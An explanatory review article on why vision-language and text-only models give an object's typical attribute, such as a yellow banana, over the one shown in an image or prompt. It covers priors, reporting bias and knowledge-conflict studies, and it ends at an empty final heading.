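# Why language models report an object's typical attribute instead of the one in the image

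## What the error is, and how a vision-language model arrives at an answer

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes both images and text as input and answers in text. VLMs sometimes report the property an object usually has instead of the one it has in the image. For example, given a photograph of a banana recoloured blue and the question "What colour is this banana?", a VLM may answer "yellow".

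VLMs make this mistake often, but not most of the time. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten openly available VLMs on 493 pictures of objects in the wrong colour. The seven smaller models scored the colour in the picture above the usual colour on 58 to 96% of the images, depending on the model. VLMs do worse at counting. In *CounterCount* (2026), sixteen VLMs gave the right number on 91.6% of ordinary images but on 49.5% of images with an altered number of parts, where most of the wrong answers were the usual number.

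A model's prior is what it predicts about an object before it uses the evidence in the current input. The typical answer is the one the prior favours, such as "yellow" for a banana, and the visible answer is the one the image supports, such as "blue" if the banana in the image is blue. The two answers agree on a factual image, and a counterfactual image is one that somebody has edited so that they differ. The bias rate counts only the answers on counterfactual images that match the typical answer, so it excludes other mistakes, such as calling the blue banana green.

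### From image patches to a word

Most VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a language model, and a small network called the connector that links them. The vision encoder is a neural network that divides the image into a grid of square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. The connector converts these vectors into visual tokens, which are in the format the language model uses. Each visual token usually stands for one patch. LLaVA-1.5, a much-studied open model, divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 576 visual tokens.

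The language model then receives a single sequence of visual tokens followed by the tokens of the question, which are words or pieces of words. It processes this sequence in layers, 28 to 32 of them in the smaller models that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested and 80 in the largest. Each layer has an attention stage and a feed-forward stage. In the attention stage, attention heads compute a weight for every earlier token and copy information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The feed-forward stage works on each position separately, and interpretability researchers have traced much of a language model's stored factual knowledge to it. Attention is therefore the only way for information about a blue patch to reach the position where the answer appears. The association between bananas and yellow is already stored in the network's parameters, and the word "banana" in the question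 is enough to evoke it without information from the image.

At the last position of the sequence, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every word in its vocabulary. To turn these scores into probabilities, it raises the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. The relative probability of two words therefore depends only on the difference between their logits, and a lead of one logit makes a word about 2.7 times as probable as the other. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that in two of their models the colour in the image, such as "blue", led the typical colour by 3.2 to 5.7 logits, making it roughly 25 to 300 times as probable. In two other models the lead was only 0.6 to 1.0 logits, which a small disturbance can reverse.

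### Three questions about one picture

For the recoloured banana, the right answer to "What colour is this banana?" is "blue", because the question is about the object in the picture. "What colour are bananas usually?" is a question about general knowledge, so the right answer is "yellow" whatever the picture contains. The right answer to "What colour is the thing in this part of the picture?" is also "blue", but that question refers to a region and doesn't mention bananas.

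Whether a question asks about "this" object or "most" objects of its kind decides which answer counts as a mistake. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman et al. (2025) built the recoloured pictures that several later studies use, and asked three VLMs both kinds of question. All three were right more than 80% of the time on the "this" questions, even for recoloured objects, but on the "most" questions they often gave the colour in the picture. Lietzow, Bitterman et al. (2026) found the same pattern in five VLMs in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*. Recolouring cut accuracy by at most 7.3 percentage points when the question was about "this strawberry". When the question was about the colour a strawberry usually has, accuracy on recoloured images fell to between 17.7 and 55.7%, because the models gave the colour in the picture. This is the reverse of the banana error, since the image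 displaces the general knowledge the question asked for. A study that pools the two wordings, or words its questions loosely, can report a bias in either direction.

Naming the object in the question can itself change a VLM's answer. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) drew a box around a recoloured object in a photograph and asked six VLMs about the same image, using either "What color is the banana inside the box?" or "What color is the object inside the box?". The probability of reporting the visible colour was 0.04 to 0.09 lower when the question named the object. For objects with no usual colour, naming made no difference or slightly raised the probability, so the drop does not come merely from a more specific noun.

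The effect is small compared with the 21 to 36% of clear images on which the six models did not report the visible colour. Some of those errors will be ordinary colour confusions. Others may still come from the prior, because a blue banana's shape identifies it as a banana even when the question doesn't name it.

### Evidence and prior as odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a compact way to describe the contest. Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, write a VLM's choice between "yes" and "no" in this form. For the choice between two colours it reads:

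log [ P(yellow | image, question) / P(blue | image, question) ] = log [ P(image | yellow, question) / P(image | blue, question) ] + log [ P(yellow | question) / P(blue | question) ]

The left side is the log-odds of the answer, which equals the difference between the two logits. The visual likelihood ratio on the right is how much more probable such an image would be if the banana were yellow than if it were blue. The prior odds are how much more probable "yellow" is than "blue" before the model receives an image. Taking logarithms turns the product of these two ratios into a sum, so the evidence and the prior can be compared on one scale.

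Suppose the prior gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 and "blue" a probability of 0.001, with the rest going to green, brown and so on. The prior odds are 900 to 1 for yellow, and their natural logarithm is 6.8. The answer then depends on how strongly the image speaks for blue. These numbers are invented for illustration:

| Evidence for blue | Visual term | Prior term | Sum | Resulting odds | Answer |
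|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (an unusable image) | 0 | +6.8 | +6.8 | 900 to 1 for yellow | yellow |
| 50 to 1 | −3.9 | +6.8 | +2.9 | 18 to 1 for yellow | yellow |
| 10,000 to 1 | −9.2 | +6.8 | −2.4 | 11 to 1 for blue | blue |

Evidence that favors blue by 50 to 1 is strong by everyday standards, but the network still answers "yellow" unless the evidence exceeds 900 to 1. The network can therefore register the blue quite well and still answer wrongly.

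The formula describes the model's behaviour. Any consistent set of probabilities can be split into a prior and a likelihood, so the split does not imply that the network stores the two separately and then adds them. Researchers can test whether the two terms, measured separately, add up to the answer the model gives when both are present.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, ran such a test on a related conflict, in which a written passage supports one answer and an image supports another. For example, the text describes a grey sky and the photograph shows a blue one. They measured the preference of four VLMs with the question alone, with the passage alone and with the image alone, then used these three numbers to predict the preference with everything present. The plain sum accounted for 48 to 72% of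 the variation. When they let text and image carry different weights, this rose to 80 to 86% for three of the models and 69% for the fourth. The prior mostly entered at about full strength, as Bayes' rule requires, but in Qwen3.5 it entered at only 53 to 66% of full strength.

This is good support for addition as a summary of how VLMs combine text with an image. The support is weaker for the banana, because Barua and colleagues did not vary the prior independently of the evidence. Xie and Alanwar tested the sum on recoloured objects, using each model's own prior and likelihood. The prediction failed their calibration check, and they dropped the comparison with an ideal observer.

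Zhang and colleagues measured a VLM's prior by replacing the image with a uniform grey square. Black, white and random-noise images gave closely similar values. They then asked three VLMs 10,791 questions about attributes that objects in ordinary photographs did not have, such as whether a denim jacket was leather. The log-odds of "yes" with the grey square barely predicted which questions would get a false "yes", with rank correlations between 0.07 and 0.18. They contrast this with correlations of 0.76 to 0.84 for what they call the visual signal. However, a high correlation was inevitable because the visual signal is the log-odds with the real image, the whole left side of the formula, and its sign determines the answer.

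The low correlation for the prior is evidence against explaining every attribute error by the prior. This result bears less directly on the blue banana, because the photographs were unedited and the prior was for "yes" over "no" rather than for yellow over blue. Even in these tests, the prior had some influence on colour. Across 49 colour words, those with a higher grey-square score also tended to get more false answers, with a correlation of 0.42. There was no relation for materials like rubber and paper.

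### When the typical answer is the right one

When a photograph of a banana is too dark to show any colour, the visual term is close to zero and the answer depends almost entirely on the prior. "Yellow" is then the best guess, and a person would make it too. If the photograph is sharp and well lit and the banana is blue, "yellow" is an error. Either the network extracted too little evidence from the picture, or it gave the prior more weight than the evidence warranted. A picture that looks sharp to a person may still give the language model little evidence if the object covers only two or three patches.

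A model that handles uncertainty well should therefore rely more on its prior as the image gets worse, and VLMs generally do. Xie and Alanwar removed the colour from their photographs in six steps and measured the effect of naming the object in the question, as a percentage of the probability that the model reported the visible colour when the question said only "object". In five of the six models, the effect was 6 to 12% on clear images and grew to between 10 and 36% by the fourth step. The sixth, InternVL3.5-8B, did not follow this pattern. The effect should grow according to the formula, but the 6 to 12% on clear images is harder to justify because the colour is plain there.

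When Barua and colleagues blurred images that conflicted with a written passage, answers similarly shifted towards the passage. For scanned documents, where the answer may depend on small print, the mildest blur was enough to make Qwen3.5-4B follow the text instead of the image. The shift was more gradual for photographs of everyday scenes.

A model that shifts its answers in the right direction may still balance the image and its prior poorly. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) gave nine models tasks from the study of human perception, such as judging the position of a marker on a line or the distance across a maze. An ideal observer's estimate is a weighted average of the measurement and the prior, and the prior's weight rises as the measurement becomes noisier. They fitted these weights to each model's answers and checked whether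 the prior's weight rose when they blurred the images. Capable models often adjusted in this way, but accurate models did not always do so. GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect when the information came as text but combined it poorly with images. The prior in these tasks is the range of values that came up earlier in the session, so the result concerns how models handle noise in general, not how they use knowledge of objects such as bananas.

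### Answering without the image, 2015 to 2018

The banana example dates from early work on visual question answering, the task of answering free-form questions about pictures. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected three questions for each of about 205,000 photographs. They told the question writers to stump a "smart robot" and to ask only questions that required the image. A network given only the question still reached 50.4% accuracy, against 57.8% for the same design with the picture. The researchers suggested that such networks exploit regularities in the questions, and gave "What color is the banana?" as an example of a question that can be answered without the picture. People who answered without the picture got 40.8%, on a slightly different test set. The network's higher score suggests it had learned patterns specific to the dataset in addition to common sense.

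Those habits were strong. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) reported in *Yin and Yang* that "yes" was correct for 68% of the yes/no questions and that a network without access to the images could answer more than 78% of them. This was partly because people wrote their questions while looking at the picture, so they tended to ask about a clock tower only when there was one. Zhang and colleagues worked with clip-art scenes, which are easy to edit. They paid people to change each scene just enough to turn a "yes" into a "no" or the reverse, and a question-only model did no better than chance on the resulting pairs.

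*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to photographs. In the original dataset, "tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is" and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". To balance the data, workers looked through 24 similar photographs for each question to find one in which the question still made sense but had a different answer. The best model at the time, trained on the old data, scored 60.4% on the old test and 54.2% on the balanced one. Training on the full balanced set raised the balanced score to 59.1%. For 22% of the questions the workers found no suitable photograph. A typical reason was that the alternative is rare, such as a banana that is not yellow.

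In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) kept the photographs unchanged but redistributed the questions between the training and test sets. They grouped questions by their opening words and their answer, and placed each group entirely in one set or the other. "White" might then be a common answer to "What color" questions in training, while "black" was the most common in testing. Accuracy fell steeply for every model they tested. On the second version of the dataset, it dropped from 52.0% to 25.0% for one widely used network and from 43.0% to 16.0% for a question-only model. The test is harsh because the habits a model learns from the training set mislead it on the test set.

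These datasets exposed priors tied to the wording of a question, where "What color is the" prompts the answer "white" whatever noun follows. The banana error instead depends on a prior about a particular object. Unedited photographs are poorly suited to measuring this kind of prior because they contain so few objects with atypical attributes, so later studies edit or generate their images.

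## How often text pairs objects with attributes, and what text-only models learn from it

The prior that makes a language model answer "yellow" for a banana comes from its training data, which is mostly text, but it doesn't always match the colour word that appears most often next to the object's name. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette et al., 2021) found that "green banana" is about 4.3 times as common as "yellow banana" in the Google Books corpus. A network that copied these counts would call bananas green. At least one small language model does, but large ones usually give an object's typical colour. The most frequent phrase, the object's most common colour in the world and the model's prior can therefore all differ.

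### Why writers leave out the obvious

Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), gave the name "reporting bias" to the gap between how common something is and how often people write about it. Their concern was programs that extract general knowledge from text, which often treat a frequent claim as a probable one. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, phrases such as "his eyes" or "my eye" occur 18.5 million times, and the same phrases with "spleen" occur 47,000 times, although nearly everybody has both. "Murdered" is more than four times as frequent as "hugged". American motorcycles crashed about 101,000 times in 2006 and aeroplanes 83 times, yet plane crashes are mentioned more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes in the web text.

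Gordon and Van Durme trace this partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, by which speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People write "a blue pencil" but rarely "a yellow pencil", because readers would assume yellow. Writers also favor facts that interest people, so they may mention an expected one, such as a death in a fire, and skip an unusual but trivial one, such as a scratch on an arm.

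The bias is large enough to change which color is mentioned most often for bananas, but not for hair. "Brown hair" occurs 595,000 times in the same data and "red hair" 383,000 times, so red is heavily over-represented but still less frequent than brown.

Text also reveals what is typical without stating it. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually do, and "the tree had no branches" implies that most trees have some. A program that only counts neighbouring words doesn't pick up these implications.

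### Phrase counts against human judgments

To measure the distortion for colour, Paik and colleagues needed a record of objects' real colours, so they built one, called CoDa, from human judgments. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, read the names of common objects and rated from 1 to 5 how often each object comes in each of the eleven basic English colours. The researchers turned each worker's ratings for an object into proportions that sum to one, then averaged them across workers. Every batch of objects included spinach as a check, and they rejected any batch in which the ratings made spinach 50% green or less. CoDa covers 521 objects.

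They then counted phrases in Google Books and Wikipedia. Write φ(o) for the number of times the name of object o occurs, and φ(c, o) for the number of times colour word c comes directly before it. Two quantities follow:

Freq(o) = 100 × Σ φ(c, o) / φ(o), summed over the eleven colours

P(c* | o) = φ(c*, o) / Σ φ(c, o), summed over the same colours

Freq(o) is the percentage of mentions of an object o that include a colour. P(c* | o) is the share of those coloured mentions with a particular colour c*. Suppose "banana" occurs 10,000 times in a corpus, including 173 times as "green banana", 40 times as "yellow banana" and 17 times as "brown banana". These counts are invented, except for the ratio of green to yellow. Freq is then 2.3%, and P is 75% for green and 17% for yellow. The other 97.7% of mentions don't affect P, although a writer who leaves out the colour probably has a yellow banana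 in mind.

Paik and colleagues expected the bias to be worst for objects with one typical colour, so they used a clustering algorithm to sort the objects into three groups, based only on how concentrated the human ratings were. "Single" objects, such as lemons and carrots, have one dominant colour. "Multi" objects, such as apples and wine, have a few. "Any" objects, such as shirts and cars, have no typical colour.

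The researchers tested fourteen versions of three text-only models, GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The largest had about 1.5 billion parameters. Each model had to complete sentences such as "Most bananas are …" with one of the eleven colours. The researchers tried several wordings and kept the best result for each object, which makes the models look better. The table compares rankings of the eleven colours by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The model columns average the results from the best version of each of the three models, and the phrase counts come from Google Books.

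| Group | Objects | Mentions with a colour word | Phrase counts and humans | Models and humans | Models and phrase counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 198 | 5.6% | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Multi | 208 | 9.7% | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Any | 115 | 20.3% | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

The first result directly supports reporting bias, since writers state a colour almost four times as often for shirts and cars as for lemons and carrots. In the second, the models' rankings were much closer to the phrase counts than to human judgment in every group. Averaged over all fourteen versions, the models matched human judgment slightly less well than the phrase counts did on single and multi objects, so they amplified the bias for those objects.

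The evidence that models do worst on single-colour objects is weaker. Their agreement with people rises only from 0.40 for the single group to 0.43 for the any group, while the correlations for individual objects within a group have a standard deviation of about 0.22. If missing colour words were the main obstacle, a fourfold difference in how often they appear in text should have produced a larger gap.

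The human ratings also only approximate the colours objects have in the world. All the workers lived in the United States, and Paik and colleagues note that carrots come in more colours in parts of Asia. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) compares CoDa with colours counted in labelled photographs and in Wikipedia sentences. For objects with one typical colour, the most frequent colour in the photographs matched the human choice 80% of the time, compared with 36% for Wikipedia. Wikipedia's most frequent colour for "penguin" was blue, because the blue penguin is a species with its own article. In the photographs, the most frequent colour for "mouse" was black because of computer mice, while people who read the word thought of a white or grey animal.

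Paik and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. CLIP does not predict words, so they trained a small classifier to read colours from its internal representations, and did the same for the text-only models. After training on 311 objects, the classifier's predictions for new objects had an average correlation with people's colour judgements of 0.64 for CLIP and 0.55 for RoBERTa. They concluded that text-only training inherently limits what a model can learn about colour. A year earlier, Shwartz and Choi's *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* had found that language models estimated common but unspoken facts better than text counts did, but overestimated very rare ones.

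### Typical colours in larger models

Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the CoDa test on much larger models. They asked T5, GPT-3 and PaLM, in versions from 350 million to 540 billion parameters, to complete "It is known that most bananas have the color …", replacing "bananas" with each object's name. In some runs they put one or five solved examples before the question. Unlike Paik and colleagues, they used a single wording, which is a harder test. The best result from the earlier small models, RoBERTa's 37.6%, fell to 7.3% with the single wording and no examples, about the level of a random guess. Given a nearly identical sentence about bananas, RoBERTa ranked "green" first.

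The next table gives results with five examples. "Correct" means the model's top colour matched the top colour in the human ratings. The sizes of the GPT-3 models are outside estimates.

| Source of the answer | Parameters | Correct, all objects | Correct, single-colour objects | Correlation with humans | Correlation with phrase counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books phrases | none | 36% | 44% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
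| GPT-3 (smallest) | 350 million | 21% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3 (largest) | 175 billion | 63% | 82% | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 44% | 53% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 58% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 65% | 81% | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Accuracy rose with size in both families, and on single-colour objects the largest models were right almost twice as often as the phrase counts. The real gap is probably wider, because Liu and colleagues sampled ten of the 540-billion-parameter model's errors on these objects and found only one clear mistake, a red picnic basket. The others were debatable, such as yellow for mangoes where the human ratings favoured orange. GPT-3, at least, is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because OpenAI trained its largest version on data up to June 2021 and CoDa came out that October.

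As PaLM grew, its answers matched people's more often and the phrase counts slightly less. These results rule out the idea that a large model merely copies the counts of neighbouring words. A model that did so would have stayed near 44% on single-colour objects and moved closer to the phrase counts as it grew.

The largest models' answers still follow phrase counts more closely than human judgments do. Human judgments correlate with phrase counts at 0.44, so a model that reproduced them perfectly would also score 0.44, but the largest models score 0.56 and 0.60. Without solved examples, the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models matched the phrase counts even more closely, at 0.65 and 0.66, and were closer to the counts than to people. In that setting GPT-3 gave the typical colour for 56% of all objects and PaLM for 43%. The five examples can't have taught PaLM the colours of hundreds of other objects,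 so they must have helped it use what it had already learned. A model's measured prior therefore depends partly on the prompt.

Liu and colleagues also varied the quantifier in their question to GPT-3. When the question used "most", as in "most bananas", 55.5% of GPT-3's answers matched the typical colour. This fell to 27.3% with "some", 22.5% with "few" and 14.0% with "no". A table of how often each colour appears with each noun could not produce this pattern, because its counts would be the same whatever the quantifier. GPT-3 had evidently learned that "most" refers to the usual case. Liu and colleagues suggest that text may mention unusual colours without a quantifier like "most", which would let a network distinguish "some bananas are green" from "most bananas are yellow".

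The prior could still come from a broader kind of frequency. A book might give an object's typical colour several sentences away from the noun, and larger networks may be better at memorising such long-range patterns, a possibility Liu and colleagues raise. They also did not have the models' training data and used Google Books as a substitute. Their experiment therefore rules out counts of adjacent pairs, but leaves open whether some richer count would predict the answers.

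A second explanation doesn't depend on statements about bananas in particular. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), a study of reporting bias in image captions, points out that colour words combine with nouns in a regular way, since black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour. A model that learns from images can therefore learn "yellow" and "banana" separately and combine them, even if the phrase "yellow banana" is rare. This helps a text-only model less, because it has no picture of a banana to apply the word to.

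A model that has overcome reporting bias may do worse on the recoloured banana. It will favour "yellow" where RoBERTa favoured "green", and "yellow" is wrong when the banana in the prompt or image is blue.

### Material, shape and size

Colour is the easiest case, because English usually puts the colour word directly before the noun. Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues extended the test to shape and material, using the labelled photographs as the standard. They first asked BERT, a text-only model with about 110 million parameters, to complete hand-written sentences. It chose the right colour from twelve options for 11.7% of objects and the right material from eighteen options for 30.0%. It chose the right shape for only 6.7%, below the 8.3% expected from random guessing among twelve shapes. The researchers suggest that text rarely mentions shape, and found fewer statements about it in Wikipedia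 than about colour or material.

They then replaced the hand-written sentences with prompts that an algorithm had tuned on other objects. Accuracy rose to 47.4% for colour, 45.2% for material and 76.1% for shape. BERT had therefore learned more about shape than the first test showed. Some of the gain may have come from the tuning, which could have biased the prompts towards a few common answers, such as round.

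*Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested a wider range of attributes on OPT, a family of text-only models from Meta. For colour, shape and material, the models chose between two options, such as "wood" and "glass" for a guitar. For the other attributes, they compared two objects, for example by assigning a higher probability to "a coin is smaller than a table" or to the reverse. Random guessing scores 50% on every attribute.

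| Attribute | OPT, 125 million parameters | OPT, 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 82% | 85% |
| Colour | 70% | 83% |
| Shape | 57% | 66% |
| Temperature | 55% | 60% |
| Size | 46% | 59% |
| Hardness | 46% | 57% |
| Height | 57% | 56% |
| Mass | 50% | 50% |

A model 1,400 times as large as the smallest scored 13 points higher on colour and size, and 3 points higher on material, which the smallest model already handled well. It did no better on height or mass. Li and colleagues attribute the good results for colour and material to how often text pairs these words with objects, as in "red apples". Writers have less reason to mention that a toaster is heavier than a wooden spoon. But the test formats differ, so part of the gap between material and mass may reflect the difficulty of comparing two objects.

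### From 2024 to 2026

Some of these results are out of date for newer models. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked language models 1,400 multiple-choice questions about perception, in text only. On the questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell, which include weight, hardness and temperature, the text-only Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 86%, and people scored 88%. These questions differ from those of Li and colleagues, but it now seems possible for a model trained on text to learn properties on which OPT scored near chance.

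Llama scored 55% on the visual questions, compared with 85% for people. Most of these questions are not about typical attributes. For instance, a model has to work out which way the opening of a "7" faces after a rotation. Questions about colour were easier than those about symbols and geometry. Training on images helped little. In four pairs of a text-only model and a VLM built on it, the VLM scored 2.3 percentage points higher on average. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69% overall, compared with 86% for people.

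*Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations* (Fukushima, Eshita and Fukuhara, 2024) examined looser associations than an object's typical colour. It compared several generations of models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with the answers of more than 10,000 Japanese participants who had matched 17 colours with words. GPT-4o, with the colours presented as images, had the best median score, about 50%, where guessing would give 10%.

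GPT-4 did better in *Large Language Models estimate fine-grained human color-concept associations* (2024), where Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues asked it to rate how strongly people associate colours with concepts, including abstract ones. Schloss Lab's *New Publication*, a notice of the 2026 journal version, reports that people could interpret charts coloured using GPT-4's ratings, in some cases better than charts based on human ratings. The researchers conclude that web-scale data hold enough information to learn these associations. GPT-4 can take images as input, so its ratings do not show how much of that information comes from text.

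## Text-only models when the prompt contradicts a common association

The blue banana problem can also occur without images. If a character in a story eats a blue banana and a question then asks what colour the banana was, the right answer is "blue", but the model's prior favours "yellow". The model reads the word "blue", so a wrong answer can't come from poor vision. Researchers call this mismatch between the prompt and what the model learned in training a knowledge conflict. They have mostly studied it with facts such as capital cities, which have one accepted answer that a model has probably memorised.

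### The substitution test

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, designed what became the usual test. They took questions that came with a passage containing the answer, such as "Who did US fight in world war 1?" and a passage about the declaration of war on Germany. A program replaced every mention of the answer with another name, so that in the new passage the United States declared war on Taiwan. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly with the original passage. Then they counted how often it answered the altered version with the original name, the substitute or something else, and calculated:

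memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

The memorisation ratio counts only original and substitute answers, so it is higher than a bias rate calculated from the same data. If a model gives the original answer to 20 questions out of 100, the substitute to 50 and something else to 30, the memorisation ratio is 29% and the bias rate is 20%.

A version of T5 trained further to answer questions from the Natural Questions dataset gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained further on questions about news articles gave it up to 75% of the time. On questions whose answers had appeared in the extra training, the memorisation ratio rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

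These scores are from 2021, and much of the memory they measure came from the extra training. In one comparison, the ratio was 27.1% for new questions whose answers had appeared in that training and 1.5% for those whose answers had not. Models trained with less relevant passages ignored the altered ones more often, presumably because they had learned that the passages were of little use. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training set, the ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9%.

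Later studies found that the way a prompt presents a contradiction strongly affects whether models follow it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts a 47% rate of memorised answers in the 2021 work with a 2024 study by Jian Xie and colleagues, in which models followed the prompt 96% of the time. It attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence, since the 2024 study used fluent passages written to support the false claim. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Fouilhé, Asher and Muller tested 31 models and found that replacing a one-sentence contradiction with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model follow the prompt more often, with a median gain of 19 percentage points. Length alone can have the opposite effect, as in *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025), where models relied more on memory under conflict as the context grew longer.

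Newer models can also make mistakes by following the prompt too readily. *Three Regimes* cites a result in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that call for the model's own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a plausible contradiction.

### Frequent subjects resist the prompt

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested whether frequency in training text predicts which facts a model still reports when the prompt contradicts them. They used Pythia, a family of open models, because its training corpus, the Pile, is public. They paired 248 countries with the capitals of other countries to make 62,992 prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They then searched the Pile's 210 million documents for each country and city, and sorted the prompts into ten equal groups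 by frequency.

The more often a country appeared in the Pile, the more often the models answered with its real capital. As models got larger, they gave more memorised answers, first for the most frequent countries and then for rarer ones. Yu and colleagues saw the same trends in GPT-2, but its training data are not public, so the Pile counts only estimate how often each country appeared in them.

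They could also remove the effect in Pythia-1.4B by multiplying the contribution of a single attention head by −0.7. Answers that followed the prompt rose from 26% to 86%, memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%, and the frequency of the country no longer mattered. The head mainly promoted words related to geography, and the same change failed on a broader set of facts, so the head doesn't control in general whether the model answers from memory or from the prompt.

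Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, extended the question to 122 relations, such as a country's official language, again with Pythia. They measured how far a model's answers about an entity depend on the sentence placed before the question, and named this quantity susceptibility:

susceptibility = Σ p(c) Σ p(a | c, q) log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

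Here q is the question about the entity, c is a context and a is an answer. The first sum runs over contexts and the second over answers, and p(a | q) is the probability of an answer averaged over the contexts. Suppose there are two equally likely contexts and two possible answers. If the model answers "Ljubljana" with probability 0.9 after one context and 0.1 after the other, the susceptibility is 0.37. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the susceptibility is 0.01.

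The experiment used 50 real entities and 50 invented ones for each relation, excluding any invented name that occurred in the training data. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 relations with open questions and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, showed no significant difference.

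Du and colleagues also counted how often each entity occurred within 50 words of its answer in the Pile, the actual training corpus. This frequency had a rank correlation of −0.23 with susceptibility. Frequent pairs rarely had high susceptibility, but the susceptibility of rare pairs ranged from low to high. Frequency in the training text therefore predicts resistance to the prompt, but only weakly for any one fact.

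### Where the frequency effect disappears

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capitals test on newer and larger models. Most of these have private training data, so the researchers estimated frequency for all of them from a general word-frequency list based on web, Wikipedia and news text. The trend held clearly in 17 of the 31 models. For some of the models, the table gives the share of prompts they answered with the real capital. "Base" models have had no training after pre-training.

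| Model | Rarest tenth of countries | Most frequent tenth | Rank correlation with frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 10.8% | 67.1% | 0.57 |
| Pythia-12B | 10.9% | 74.5% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2.0% | 65.9% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25.3% | 24.0% | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4% | 9.3% | 0.07 |

The result for Qwen3-14B means little, because the model almost always follows the prompt and so leaves no room for a frequency effect. That does not explain why Qwen3-Base-14B showed no clear effect, since it gave the real capital for 21 to 32% of prompts in every frequency group. Fouilhé and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is the amount of training. Qwen3 reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion, so Qwen3 may have learned even the capitals of rarely mentioned countries well. The second is that their word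 list doesn't match Qwen3's training data. If the first explanation is right, frequency matters only until a model has learned a fact well, and most large models have probably learned the colour of bananas that well.

A low rate of memorised answers can also mean that the model never learned them. The Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the book authors in the test even when the prompt contained no contradiction, so they could hardly have answered from memory when it gave a false author.

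The wording of the question had a larger effect than frequency. Qwen3-14B gave the real capital for 0% of prompts with the wording "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and 95% with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". A study that uses only one wording can therefore make the same model appear to rely on its memory almost always or not at all. *Task Matters* (2025) addresses part of this problem by counting something as a model's knowledge only if the model gives the same answer under every wording tested and rejects the alternatives.

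### Whether a frequent alternative is easier to accept

The odds formula for evidence and prior suggests that a model should follow the prompt more easily when the answer in it is common, because the prior against that answer is weaker. Longpre and colleagues found some support for this. They replaced the names of people in their passages with names from five popularity groups, using monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate frequency. T5 gave the new name as its answer more often when the name was more popular. This held for questions from the training set and for new questions whose answers the model had trained on, but other questions showed no clear pattern.

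Yu and colleagues found the opposite with counts from the real corpus. The models used the city in the prompt less often when it was more frequent in the corpus. For example, Pythia answered with Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, more often than with Beijing. This may be because every false answer in their test was the capital of another country. A prompt that gives Beijing as the capital of Poland contradicts what the model has learned about both Poland and Beijing. Neither study tested this explanation.

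"Blue" is a common word that rarely occurs next to "banana". When the prompt says a banana is blue, a model could be more likely to answer "blue" because the word is common, or less likely because the pair is rare. The results on capitals and people's names don't show which.

### Frequency and inference

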